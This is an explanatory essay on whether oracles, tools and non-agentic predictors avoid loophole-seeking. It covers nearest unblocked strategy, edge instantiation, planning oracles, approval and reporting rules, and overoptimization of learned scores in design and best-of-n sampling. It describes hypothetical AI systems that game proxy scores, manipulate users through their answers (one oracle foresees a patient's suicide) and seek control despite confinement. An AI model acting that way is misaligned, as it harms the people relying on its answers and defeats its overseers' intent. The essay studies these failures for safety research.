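# Whether oracles, tools and non-agentic AI designs avoid loophole-seeking

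## What are loophole-seeking, oracles, tools and non-agentic AI?

In AI safety, loophole-seeking means finding an option that satisfies the letter of a rule or goal but defeats its purpose. It results from search and doesn't require malice. When designers forbid one way of producing a result, a system that searches through many ways tends to find a similar one that the prohibition misses. Designers can respond by writing better prohibitions. They can also build an oracle, which only answers questions; a tool, which computes and displays information for a person to use or discard; or a non-agentic predictor, which only reports probabilities. Some researchers argue that these systems have no loopholes to look for because they do not search over outcomes in the world.

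The proposals are older than today's language models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name "oracle", according to *Oracle AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways of controlling an oracle. In the same year Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tools in a critique available on LessWrong as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Bostrom classified the designs in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In 2026 the research organization LawZero published a safety case for its Scientist AI, a predictor that it hopes to keep free of goals.

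### Scoring options and returning the best

Suppose a courier firm's program lists four delivery routes, estimates the minutes for each and returns the quickest. School Lane takes 17 minutes, Church Lane 18, the ring road 24 and the motorway 26, so the program returns School Lane. Parents at the school complain, and the firm deletes School Lane from the list. The program now returns Church Lane, which runs behind the same school, and the vans pass the back gate instead of the front.

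The program ranks routes only by travel time. Children do not affect the score, and nothing in the program opposes the parents. The second-fastest route resembles the fastest because both save time by cutting through the streets around the school. Optimization at any scale works the same way, by scoring the options and keeping the best. A more capable system generates options that nobody listed for it, which makes it harder to get the deletions right.

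Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, calls the pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, to which he contributed heavily, defines it using an option *X* that some criterion ranks best and a penalty *P* that the designers think excludes everything inside *X*. The next-best option may then be *X′*, the option most like *X* that does not trigger *P*.

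Yudkowsky's illustration is an AI whose programmers give it the goal of human happiness, measured on the states of human brains. At first the results look good. The AI organizes files, tells funny jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers add computing power, the range of options that the AI can consider widens, and a plan to give people heroin comes out on top. For the sake of argument Yudkowsky lets the programmers see each plan before anything happens and edit the goal without resistance. They add one penalty after another:

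| The programmers penalize | The plan that comes out on top next |
|---|---|
| the AI giving people heroin (−100 points) | giving people cocaine |
| giving any drug on the schedule of prohibited drugs | inventing a happiness drug that is not on the schedule |
| the AI forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug | building a separate machine to give them heroin |
| any machine forcibly giving people heroin | paying humans to do it |
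| anyone giving people such drugs against their will | an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use |
| AIs persuading humans to use drugs | taking out the garbage for landladies again |

After the apparent success in the final row, the AI keeps becoming more capable until the programmers can no longer edit its goal. It can then do something that none of the penalties covers, which is to alter human brains to produce extreme quantities of their own opiates and look after the twitching bodies.

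Yudkowsky also describes the story in general terms. On round *i*, the AI has preferences *U*ᵢ, and the best option it can attain under them, *X*ᵢ, is bad. The programmers add a penalty *P*ᵢ, giving new preferences *U*ᵢ₊₁, whose best option seems acceptable. Then the set of options grows, and the new best option, *X*ᵢ₊₁, differs from *X*ᵢ by the smallest change that escapes *P*ᵢ. Each patch therefore works on the options available when the programmers test it, but they learn little from the test about the options that a more capable version will find.

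Yudkowsky thinks people underrate the difficulty because a few words can stand for something very complicated. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules that are not poisonous has an enormously complicated boundary. A short instruction such as "do this, only not in some weird worthless way" stands for something even more complicated.

The happiness story is a thought experiment, so it shows only that the pattern is coherent. Arbital's evidence that the pattern occurs comes from human behavior. After a law bans a profitable practice, businesses often switch to a similar one that barely complies. Yudkowsky expects an AI to do the same only under certain conditions, mainly that it searches a domain too rich for anyone to describe every option close to the forbidden one.

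Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the discussion under the entry that nobody sensible would build a system on the plan "maximize this, except by those methods", because it looks doomed from the start. Yudkowsky replied that what matters is whether advanced systems will take the maximum of *anything* over a rich space of options. He thought they would, and took Christiano to think they would not. The case for non-agentic AI depends on much the same question.

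### Edge instantiation

Even before anyone has blocked any options, the highest-scoring one is often an extreme case that the designers would not recognize as what they asked for. Yudkowsky calls this tendency edge instantiation.

Arbital's *Edge instantiation* gives the standard example, which borrows from the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone tells an artificial agent to add water to a cauldron, meaning about four buckets, and the agent floods the workplace. In the simplest version, the fault is in the agent's score, which rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four.

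The designer foresees a flood and forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material in total. The agent moves only 50 kilograms to build helpers, but they build more helpers, which flood the workplace. The limit excludes one extreme, but the new maximum is another extreme instead of the ordinary four buckets. This is therefore also an example of the nearest unblocked strategy.

A more careful designer might cap the score, giving 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. This helps less than it seems to, because an agent that maximizes its *expected* score still gains by raising the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. It can do so with extra helpers that keep refilling the cauldron in case one breaks down or somebody removes water.

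Arbital credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push every unconstrained feature to an extreme value. For example, Bill Hibbard made an early proposal to train AIs to make humans smile, using pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky answered that the score didn't constrain the size of the faces, so the largest possible number of them would require the smallest possible faces, and the best solution would be a universe full of molecular ones. He presents edge instantiation as a hypothesis about advanced systems. If it is true, most simple repairs fail, but it doesn't prove that no repair exists.

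### Agents, oracles, tools and predictors

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* divides advanced AI into four "castes", which *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014) summarizes for an online reading group. An oracle only answers questions; a pocket calculator is a narrow example. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-range. A tool is a system that its designers did not intend to show goal-directed behavior.

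The castes overlap. According to Grace, Bostrom says that an oracle could be a tool with nothing agent-like about it or a rational agent that can act only through its answers, and that each caste could more or less imitate the others. Arbital's *Oracle* classifies oracles as a type of genie. The word "oracle" also has an unrelated meaning in the theory of computation, where it refers to a black box that instantly solves a given mathematical problem.

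When considering loophole-seeking, it helps to sort the designs by what they output and who acts on that output. For example, a hospital director might type "cut this hospital's waiting times".

An agent chooses actions for their expected consequences and carries them out. An agent with access to the booking system moves appointments, messages patients and brings in temporary staff, then checks the figures and continues. Genies and sovereigns are agents.

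A planning oracle searches for a plan in the same way and prints it. The director reads, say, twelve steps for reorganizing surgery, and the hospital's managers decide whether to carry them out. The term comes from Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), an answer to Karnofsky. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 16*, distinguishes searching for a plan that would work if people followed it from searching for a message that would produce the result once people read it. The first search can select a plan that would slash waiting times but sounds so appalling that the director will refuse it, whereas the second favors whatever text gets the director to act.

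An oracle answers questions, so the director has to ask one, such as "Why do patients wait longest for knee surgery?" The oracle answers that two of the six operating theaters are empty on Fridays for lack of anesthetists. The director still has to find a remedy.

Karnofsky's model for a tool is Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and traffic and shows the best one. The user can change a setting and look again, print the route, or ignore it. In the hospital, a tool displays a ranked list of options (Friday shifts, a second scanner, text message reminders), each with a score and its likely side effects. In Karnofsky's scheme, an agent and a tool both start by calculating from existing data which action would maximize some quantity. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarizes the calculation, including its steps and the other actions that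 scored well. The tool also takes its data as fixed. It can report that more data would improve the answer, but people decide whether to collect any.

A tool of this sort closely resembles the planning oracle because the first step is the same. The main difference is that the tool shows its ranking, while the oracle may show only the top option. Karnofsky put great weight on the second step. Neither step instructs the program to maximize anything through its report, so he saw no reason to expect the report to be deceptive. The tool might still misread a question and rank the wrong option first.

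With a non-agentic predictor, all proposals come from the director. If the director suggests opening the empty theaters on Fridays, the predictor returns a probability, say 70%, that the typical wait will then fall below ten weeks by June.

Predicting well takes a kind of optimization. In an early essay that Grace quotes, Yudkowsky argued that answering questions requires goals, because a system has to pick the few right answers out of a vast space of possible ones. Grace's notes contain a reply that seems right. Suppose a machine takes in someone's plan and describes its major consequences. Few possible descriptions would be as accurate, but the machine selects this one for its accuracy and not for its effect on the world. Outcome-directed search means choosing an output because of what that output will probably bring about. An agent does this by definition, but whether oracles, tools and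 predictors can avoid it is disputed.

### Confinement is a different idea

Much of the writing on oracles instead describes a dangerous system that is kept confined while people ask it questions. Karnofsky complained that earlier discussions had treated the oracle as an unfriendly AI "trapped in a box". Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, still describe it roughly that way, as a design that leaves a potentially dangerous agent no action except answering. They warn that most oracles would have a motive to gain more control over the world by manipulating their users through the answers. Boxing the system limits how it can affect the world but doesn't remove that motive.

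Luke Muehlhauser's taxonomy, as summarized on LessWrong, draws the same line. It separates oracles with goals, which would be safe only if those goals were fully compatible with human ones, from informative machines with no goals, including systems that only predict. One supporter of tools, commenting on Grace's post, rejected this division, arguing that oracles obviously have goals, though narrow ones, and that their safety comes from limits on what they can do, such as halting after using a fixed amount of energy. That may be a good defense of confinement, but the argument about loopholes concerns systems without goals, whether or not they are also confined.

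### The claim and five objections

The claim under test is that an AI which only answers, predicts or suggests does not choose its outputs for what they will bring about, and therefore has no loopholes to look for. Critics have raised five objections:

1. A plan or answer that comes from a powerful search can already contain the loophole, whoever carries it out.
2. Training that rewards answers according to how people rate them rewards persuasion along with truth.
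3. A prediction can change the event it predicts, so a system that gains from accuracy may gain from forecasts that make themselves true.
4. Goals can enter a system that nobody meant to have any, either during training, a danger that *Tools versus agents* raises, or through surrounding software that calls the model repeatedly and acts on what it returns.
5. Agents may simply win, because people are slow and scarce next to machines and, as Grace notes, there may be strong pressure to automate their part of the decision, an outcome that the title of *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* announces.

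## Why would a system that does not search over outcomes have no loopholes to find?

When the courier firm deleted School Lane, its program chose the next-ranked option, Church Lane. A system that doesn't rank options this way has no next option to choose. Supporters of oracles, tools and predictors base their argument on this difference. Their argument doesn't depend on the system having good values or being unaware of loopholes.

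### What loophole-seeking requires

Arbital argues that people should expect nearest unblocked strategies given three preconditions:

1. The AI selects actions for their consequences, or it runs some other search that can move from a blocked option to a similar one meeting the same criterion.
2. The domain is too rich for anyone to be sure of having described every relevant neighbor of the blocked option.
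3. The designers cannot specify exactly what they want in that domain.

Two board games show how a precondition for loopholes can fail. Tic-tac-toe has only nine squares, so if designers make a program averse to the center, they can check the other eight and confirm that none serves the same purpose while falling outside the definition of "center". Chess is far too big for that, and people can't reliably identify the winning moves. But they can specify exactly which final positions count as a win, so a chess program can work toward those without an endless series of patches. This only helps a program that plays reasonably well. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of a very early program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If the programmers forbid that move, the program may throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reason.

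Designers can't shrink a hospital to nine squares, and nobody has defined a good hospital as exactly as the rules of chess define checkmate. Designers can choose how a system selects its outputs, so the search is the precondition they have most hope of removing. (Arbital itself recommends working on the richness of the domain: keep the search, but let it range only over kinds of plan that people have actively approved, instead of over everything conceivable minus a blacklist.)

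Removing the search is enough because the search is what finds the loophole. A rich domain more or less guarantees that a near substitute exists, but it sits among a vast number of irrelevant options. A search picks it out because it scores well for the same reason as the original. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the safety case for LawZero's Scientist AI, makes a similar point in statistical terms. It says that aiming is recognizable because the system reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behavior would almost never reach. Finding such a rare outcome takes some signal of getting closer. A predictor that never had that signal will still make mistakes, some of them bad, but it has no particular tendency to make the ones that get around a hospital's rules.

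### Search without an agent

The phrase about "some other search" in the first precondition matters a good deal, because it covers planning oracles as well as agents.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, an essay from the LessWrong debate, describes an imaginary list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. The essay argues that most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, and that most of those do so in ways that conflict with human values, because human values take a lot of information to specify while the general method of pursuing a goal takes little. This argument applies before anyone has chosen a plan. Its claims about proportions are intuitions, since nobody can count the plans, but the ranking alone can put a harmful plan on top whatever the proportions are. Yudkowsky made a related point against Karnofsky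 in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*.

Removing a system's ability to act does not stop it from searching, so whether it has loopholes to find depends on how it selects its output.

### Three selection rules

Let *A* be the set of answers a system could give. A system that follows an outcome rule selects

answer = arg max over *a* in *A* of E[*U* | the system releases *a*]

Here *U* measures how good the resulting state of the world is, E[…] averages it over everything that might happen, weighted by probability, and "arg max" means the option that makes this average largest. The words after the bar mean that each answer is scored by what happens when people read it. If someone blocks the winning answer, the system returns the remaining answer with the best expected outcome. In a rich domain, that answer often leads to the same result by a slightly different route.

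An approval rule selects

answer = arg max over *a* in *A* of E[*R*(*a*)]

where *R*(*a*) is the rating that a reader will give to *a*. The state of the hospital no longer appears in the score, except so far as the reader takes it into account. The search remains. If someone blocks the top answer, its replacement is the one that the reader will like almost as much, which may be the same flattering content in different words. When the rating comes from a real person who has read the answer, the approval rule is just the outcome rule with *U* set equal to *R*, because a rating is also something that happens in the world.

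A reporting rule has no maximum in it:

report = P(*y* | *x*, *D*)

Here *y* is the statement someone asks about, *x* is the situation described in the question, and *D* is data fixed before anyone asks. Only one number satisfies the rule. If someone blocks that number, the rule does not define a next-best one, so the system returns nothing.

### Five answers and one prohibition

Suppose the typical recorded wait at the hospital is 14 weeks, and the director has agreed to carry out whatever the system suggests. The system could give any of five answers. All the figures are invented.

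| Answer | Expected recorded wait in June | Director's expected rating | Chance of a recorded wait below ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike off patients who miss one phone call | 5 weeks | 4 out of 10 | 97% |
| Strike off patients who don't answer one letter | 6 weeks | 5 out of 10 | 95% |
| Open the empty theaters on Fridays | 9 weeks | 7 out of 10 | 70% |
| Send reminders by text message | 12 weeks | 9 out of 10 | 10% |
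| Send reminders through an app | 13 weeks | 8 out of 10 | 6% |

With *U* set to reward short recorded waits, the outcome rule selects the phone call scheme. If the hospital forbids striking patients off for missing a call, the system suggests striking them off for not answering a letter. This also shortens the waiting list by removing patients who still need surgery. Opening the theaters, which would treat people, ranks third, so a second prohibition would bring it to the top of this short list of options. A system that generates its own options would probably find something else first, such as moving patients to a separate list called "awaiting assessment".

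The prohibition does not change the approval rule's choice, which was already text reminders. They are cheap and nobody objects to them, but they do little to shorten the wait. If the hospital bans text reminders, the system selects the app instead.

Under the reporting rule, the system has no list to work through. The director asks whether the phone call scheme would bring the recorded wait below ten weeks, and the system's estimate is 97%. If the hospital blocks that reply, the director gets nothing. The system doesn't offer the letter scheme instead, because whether that scheme would work is a different question. The system may still be able to predict that the letter scheme would work. If someone asked what a manager desperate to hit the target might do, a good predictor should describe both schemes.

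The director could also ask about all five schemes in turn and adopt whichever gets the highest percentage. The director would then be searching over outcomes by hand, and would end up with the phone call scheme or the letter scheme, just as before. The reporting rule keeps the system from searching, but it doesn't stop the person or program asking the questions from doing so.

A skeptic might also point out that any rule can be rewritten as a maximization, including this one. Let *p* be the true conditional probability and *r* the system's report, and score each report by its squared error. The expected error is *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*². Its slope is 2(*r* − *p*), which is zero when *r* = *p*, so minimizing the expected error yields exactly the probability that the rule specifies.

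Suppose engineers build the predictor as this search and block the 97% by deleting 0.97 from the permitted reports. The program then returns 0.96 or 0.98, and the director learns almost exactly what the hospital meant to withhold. This loophole is modest, because the substitute is almost as accurate as the blocked report and has no tendency to shorten waiting lists. Still, for the reporting rule to pass the test, engineers have to withhold the whole reply instead of deleting one value.

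### The reporting rule in LawZero's design

LawZero's design gives its predictor no feedback on the effects of its outputs. Bengio and colleagues define a target, P*ₙ*(*y* | *x*), as the probability a perfect reasoner would assign to *y* given *x*, based on a prior (its probabilities before seeing any data) and a fixed dataset of *n* observations. The predictor approximates this target. They call a predictor honest if the prior, the class of models and the data determine its outputs, without any measure of the outputs' effects. An honest predictor can still be wrong if there is too little data, the prior is bad or the computing power is insufficient. It can also forecast what deceptive people will do and what its own published answers will cause.

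A separate layer of code decides whether to release each prediction. It has the predictor estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with abstaining. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the code outputs "noprediction", which can trigger a safe fallback. This check depends on predicted consequences, but it mostly chooses between releasing one given answer and withholding it, which leaves little to search over. For any other choices, the design requires explicit criteria that people can audit.

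All of this is still a specification. For example, the paper sets out requirements for the step that sorts raw text into facts and mere claims before training, but it doesn't give a finished algorithm.

### Karnofsky's case for tools

Karnofsky had described something close to the reporting rule fifteen years earlier, when he argued by phone and email with Jaan Tallinn about the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn, a programmer, supported the institute, and Karnofsky doubted that its research would matter.

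Karnofsky sketched a two-line program that computes a prediction from some data and a hypothetical action, then prints it. He agreed that such a program could be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. But he saw no need for a special mechanism to stop it from improving itself, because it only predicts and prints. Tallinn had worried that an oracle might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or check an answer. Karnofsky replied that nobody would have to authorize the program to make decisions about hardware, since it could calculate with what it had. This restriction is important because a system that acquired machines or data to improve its answers would be choosing actions for their consequences.

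Karnofsky made the argument publicly in 2012, in his LessWrong critique *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He explained that Google Maps has "no reason to try to 'trick'" its user because no utility function (a formula scoring how desirable each outcome is) drives the program, though an observer could fit one to its behavior, as to any behavior. He called it a category error to say that such a tool wants something.

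He also argued that tools were the normal case. Watson, the IBM computer that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, acted as an agent when it spoke its answers, but could just as easily display its leading candidates with a score for each. Practically all the software he knew of could run this way, so he thought people should expect the same of advanced AI. His argument rested on an intuition that intelligence involves listing and scoring possible actions before executing any, so programmers can leave out the execution. He said he was not highly confident in this intuition.

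Google Maps is a weaker example than the two-line program. A few days after sending the two lines, Karnofsky sent Tallinn a longer sketch of what he called a Google Maps AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks). The system predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome against what the user asked for and reports the action with the highest score. If someone deletes that action, the system reports the next one. Karnofsky's point about trickery holds here too, because the system scores the actions and not the wording of the report, but the top action can still contain a loophole.

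His safeguard was that the user could add a constraint and ask again. The programmers in Yudkowsky's happiness story could do the same, but it only helped them for a while.

Tallinn doubted that anyone could cleanly separate AIs that maximize something from AIs that don't. He suggested that an oracle might have the implicit goal of maximizing the probability that its answer is true, and said that nearly every AI contains subroutines explicitly designed to maximize something. Karnofsky replied that he had often heard this argument and that it had never made sense to him, at least for programs not built to rewrite their own code or collect their own data.

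The point about subroutines seems weak, because changes at the hospital can't improve the fit of a subroutine that maximizes fit to a fixed dataset. The implicit goal is more worrying if "true" means true in June, because an answer can affect what happens by then. Fixing the data in advance is meant to rule that out.

### Will advanced systems maximize something anyway?

The approval rule is relevant to Christiano's exchange with Yudkowsky in the comments under Arbital's entry. Christiano agreed with most of the entry, but he read the endless patching as an argument against building AI that pursues an explicit, directly defined goal. He thought AI researchers who dismissed the problem might be expecting advanced systems to work some other way. He argued that if people want something nobody can define explicitly, they have to build a system that doesn't maximize an explicit definition.

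Yudkowsky asked whether advanced systems would maximize anything over a rich space. He expected Christiano to say no and cite approval agents, a proposed design that chooses actions by how highly an overseer would rate them. Yudkowsky predicted that approval agents would maximize too, once somebody worked out the architecture in more detail. He also promised to edit the entry to trace the problem to "bounded maximizing" as well as consequentialism.

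The approval rule as written above supports Yudkowsky's argument, because it picks the highest-rated option and a similar answer can replace one that is blocked. Christiano's argument requires a milder approval system, perhaps one that rates a handful of actions suggested by a person, which would be too few to include a close substitute. Their exchange doesn't settle which kind engineers would build. An oracle that generates thousands of candidate answers and releases the best-rated one would fit Yudkowsky's description, even though it only answers questions.

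### Search when the system runs and selection during training

The three rules describe what a system does when somebody uses it. Training happens earlier and is also a search, because it adjusts and compares versions of the system and keeps those that score well. A system that compares no options when it runs can still have behaviors that came from this earlier search over outcomes.

Suppose a firm trains a thousand versions of the hospital predictor, each producing its percentages in a single calculation. It lends one to each of a thousand hospitals for a year, then sells the version whose hospital recorded the steepest fall in waiting times. That version may well exaggerate the benefits of striking patients off the waiting list, since a director who believed its forecasts would have adopted the scheme. If the firm discovers the bias and replaces that version with the runner-up, the replacement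 will probably have a similar bias, even though none of the versions ever ranked a plan.

Bengio and colleagues forbid developers from choosing between checkpoints, the copies of a network saved at different stages of training, based on what happened after people used their forecasts. Developers may compare checkpoints only by measurements on the fixed training dataset. Bengio and colleagues call training consequence-invariant when its objective and updates depend only on that dataset and the prior. Developers can still record what happened after a forecast as ordinary data for a future training run.

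Many language models are instead trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's outputs. Bengio and colleagues say that this explicitly rewards outputs for their effects on evaluators' preferences. Training selects for outputs that evaluators approve of, even if the finished model writes only one answer and doesn't compare it with alternatives.

Training on fixed data could in principle produce a network that runs a search internally and pursues a goal that nobody gave it. Consequence-invariant training doesn't directly reward such a search for its effects on the world, which makes the search less likely to develop but doesn't rule it out.

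## Does asking for a plan instead of an action remove the problem?

A planning oracle leaves the action to people, but it still searches over outcomes to find its plan. Karnofsky described his "Google Maps AGI" as a short program, which makes it easy to see where the search happens.

### Karnofsky's program, line by line

The program appears in the correspondence of Karnofsky and Tallinn, in an email from May 2011. With simpler names, it looks like this:

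```
score = build_score(request)
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    if score(outcome) beats the best so far:
        best = action
report(best)
```

The first line turns the request into a formula for scoring outcomes. Karnofsky imagined a function that understands what a speaker wants about as well as a person does. If the hospital director asks for shorter waits and the function returns a formula that scores recorded waits instead of actual ones, every later line uses the wrong formula.

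The loop then goes through a fixed set of possible actions, which includes striking off patients who miss a phone call unless somebody has removed that option. For each action, the program predicts what would happen if people carried it out, using a fixed body of data too large for any person to process. Karnofsky thought only this prediction step needed abilities beyond those of people and computers at the time. When he asked Tallinn which part worried him, Tallinn named the same step.

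The next two lines compare each predicted outcome with the best so far and keep the better one. When the loop ends, the program has chosen the phone call scheme.

The last line displays the chosen action. Karnofsky wanted an interface that would break the action into its parts and show predictions for different dates and assumptions. Replacing `report(best)` with `execute(best)` would turn the program into an agent. A useful agent would also look at the results and run the loop again, but its first choice would be the one the oracle prints, because both programs select the loophole before they reach the line that differs.

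### Yudkowsky's reply

In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky called four parts of the program "magical", meaning only that nobody had said how they would work. The four parts were understanding what the user wants, modeling the world, finding a good plan without trying every possible plan, and explaining the plan to the user.

No computer can run the loop over every possible action. With twelve steps and ten options for each, there are a trillion possible plans, and a real hospital has far more than ten options per step. Google Maps doesn't check every route either. Route-finding programs typically estimate the distance left and skip routes that look unpromising, and some of the faster ones may return a route slightly longer than the best. Yudkowsky concluded that a planner's answer would depend partly on the user's goal and partly on which plans its methods could produce with little computation.

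This matters for edge instantiation because any stage that ranks options can push the plan to an extreme. Arbital describes a system that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999 instead of requiring the maximum. Adding four buckets of water to the cauldron passes, but so does flooding the room. If the part that suggests plans favors those that take up the least disk space, the system may still choose the flood. Similarly, a director might ask for any plan that would probably bring the recorded wait below ten weeks. If the planner generates plans with short descriptions first, "strike off patients who miss a call" will come up before a twelve-step plan to staff the empty theaters.

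Yudkowsky also doubted that a powerful planner could be a simple program. Computer scientists took about thirty years to show that any position of a Rubik's Cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, and they had to invent new methods and write new code to do it. A planner that outdid humanity on problems like this would also have to do original research. One commenter objected that this applies only to the most powerful tools, since Google Maps works without doing any original research. The objection is fair for modest tools, but Karnofsky's program was supposed to be an AGI.

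People may also be unable to check the answer. Yudkowsky noted that Deep Blue, the chess computer, could recommend moving a pawn, but the full basis for that move was a tree of billions of possible move sequences. He also described an oracle that prints a DNA sequence with a claim that the resulting protein will cure cancer. He said people couldn't verify for themselves even that the protein would fold as predicted.

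Part of that example is out of date. According to *CONFIDE* (2025), structure predictors have essentially reached experimental resolution for single-chain proteins. In more realistic biological settings, they can still assign high confidence to badly wrong structures, which can lead a drug project to pursue the wrong compounds. People can now check much more than in 2012, but they often rely on another learned model, which makes its own errors.

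### Adding "understandable" to the score

An obvious response is to require an understandable plan and include understandability in the score. The program then needs a measure of understanding, such as how closely the user's beliefs match the facts after the user reads the report. To calculate it, the program has to predict how the user will react to each possible explanation. Karnofsky's loop scored only the actions, but with this measure the program also chooses its words for their effect on the reader.

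Yudkowsky borrowed an example of what could go wrong from a commenter, Viliam_Bur. Someone asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle answers that there is no way, that the person will die soon and that the report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that the person will respond by committing suicide, which would eliminate the disease at no cost and make the report accurate.

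The score in this story covers accuracy and cost but not the patient's life. Other scores cause other problems. If the program scored only how good the outcome was for the user, it might report something false because believing it would lead the user to a better outcome. If it scored the user's happiness, it would favor explanations that persuade people to take drugs.

One reader objected that the oracle contradicts itself when it says there is no cure and then counts the death as one. But its builders might have asked only for an answer that was technically correct and cheap. Another reader argued that a tool would choose its answer separately from its wording, so somebody would have to program this behavior deliberately. That is true of Karnofsky's original loop, but not once the builders start scoring explanations, which they might do for safety.

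### Designs that exploit a learned model

Engineers already use narrow planning oracles. They want a wing, a protein or a crystal with certain properties, but testing each candidate is slow, so they train a model to predict the test results. A program then searches for the design with the best predicted results. The program only outputs a design and cannot act.

Even random prediction errors make the chosen plan look better than it is. Suppose a thousand hospital plans would all lead to a ten-week wait, and the predictions have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one week. The shortest predicted wait will be just under seven weeks, because the search selects the plan whose error most understates the wait. With only ten plans, the shortest predicted wait would be about eight and a half weeks.

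*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) calls this overstatement the selection tax. It proves that if the errors average zero and have a typical size σ, the expected tax on the best of *N* candidates is at most 2σ√(ln *N*). With normally distributed errors, the tax can grow at that rate, so searching more widely makes the prediction for the winner less trustworthy.

In the hospital example, the winning plan is disappointing but no worse than the others. A search does more damage when the model's errors favor particular bad designs. Ma and Zhao tested this on tasks where they knew every true result, including a choice among 576 settings for a program that classifies breast cancer data. Two models built the same way did about equally well on randomly chosen settings, overrating 24.7% and 25.2% of them by more than the tolerance. But when Ma and Zhao took each model's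 top choice from pools of 1,000 random draws, one model overrated its top choice every time and the other never did.

In *WingBench*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a program search for efficient wings using 4,096 predictions from a learned aerodynamic model. They then tested the 32 best-scoring wings in a detailed airflow simulation, and ran the whole search ten times at each of three loads. The simulation returned a valid result for 0% of the wings at low load, 26% at medium load and 37% at high load. The learned model was trained only on successful simulations, and it often predicted strong performance for kinds of wing on which the simulation fails.

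In many of these failures, the software couldn't build a usable grid around the wing or the calculation didn't finish properly, so they don't prove that the wings couldn't fly. The winning wings that did get a valid result were very efficient, but most of the top-scoring designs were in regions where nobody could confirm the score.

Another version of the program used each result to decide which wing on its saved list to test next. The share of valid results barely changed, at 0%, 27% and 35%, because the wings on the list tended to have the same weaknesses. When the program used the results to generate new designs instead, the share rose to 4%, 77% and 77%.

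The pattern also appears in other fields. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and Yuan, 2025), a review of methods for designing proteins and materials from existing data, calls the problem objective hacking. The search moves to designs unlike any in the data, where the model can wrongly predict excellent performance. In *Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the learned model's score for the best DNA sequences kept rising, but after about 80 rounds of search, the score from a separate reference model spiked briefly and then declined.

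*HFORD* (2026) describes an "optimization illusion" in the design of chip components. The learned model predicts that an optimized design will match the target almost perfectly, but an electromagnetic simulation shows that it misses by a wide margin, even though the model was accurate on ordinary test designs.

Ma and Zhao describe a materials science campaign that screened millions of candidate crystals by their predicted stability. An automated laboratory guided by those rankings reported dozens of new compounds, but independent researchers later concluded that most were misidentified or already known. This case is weaker evidence about search, because the learned rankings did not cause the errors in identifying what the laboratory had made.

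### The best of *n* answers

Language models provide a simpler test when the questions have known answers. In best-of-*n* sampling, a model writes *n* answers to a question, a second learned model (the reward model) scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. A larger *n* makes it more likely that at least one answer is right, but also that the reward model badly overrates a wrong one.

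Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had Llama-3.2-3B write up to 512 answers per question and measured how often the selected answer was correct. They also tried lowering the scores of unusual answers. To do this, they trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtracted the network's error on an answer from that answer's score.

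| Questions | Highest accuracy at any *n* | Accuracy at *n* = 512 | Accuracy at *n* = 512 with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% |

Without the penalty, accuracy fell on all three sets as *n* grew past its best value, and on the reasoning questions almost every selected answer was wrong at the largest *n*. Llama-3.2-3B is small and far weaker than today's best models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the mechanism is more general.

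Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain the fall by comparing two bell curves, one for the scores of correct answers and one for the scores of wrong answers. Let the correct answers' scores have mean μ*c* and standard deviation σ*c*, and the wrong answers' scores have mean μ*w* and standard deviation σ*w*. If correct answers score higher on average, selection helps at first. If wrong answers vary more, their highest scores eventually overtake. This happens at roughly

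*n*\* = exp[(μ*c* − μ*w*)² / (2(σ*w* − σ*c*)²)]

Suppose correct answers average 1 point with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.4. The turning point is then about 23 answers. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.2 instead, the turning point is about 270,000 answers, which few users would reach. The formula is approximate and leaves out how common correct answers are, but it explains why the same procedure can look safe with one reward model and fail quickly with another.

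Yano and colleagues checked the idea using 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. They scored the answers with six highly ranked reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. As the number of answers *n* grew, accuracy often improved slowly, leveled off or fell, although the chance that at least one answer was correct kept rising.

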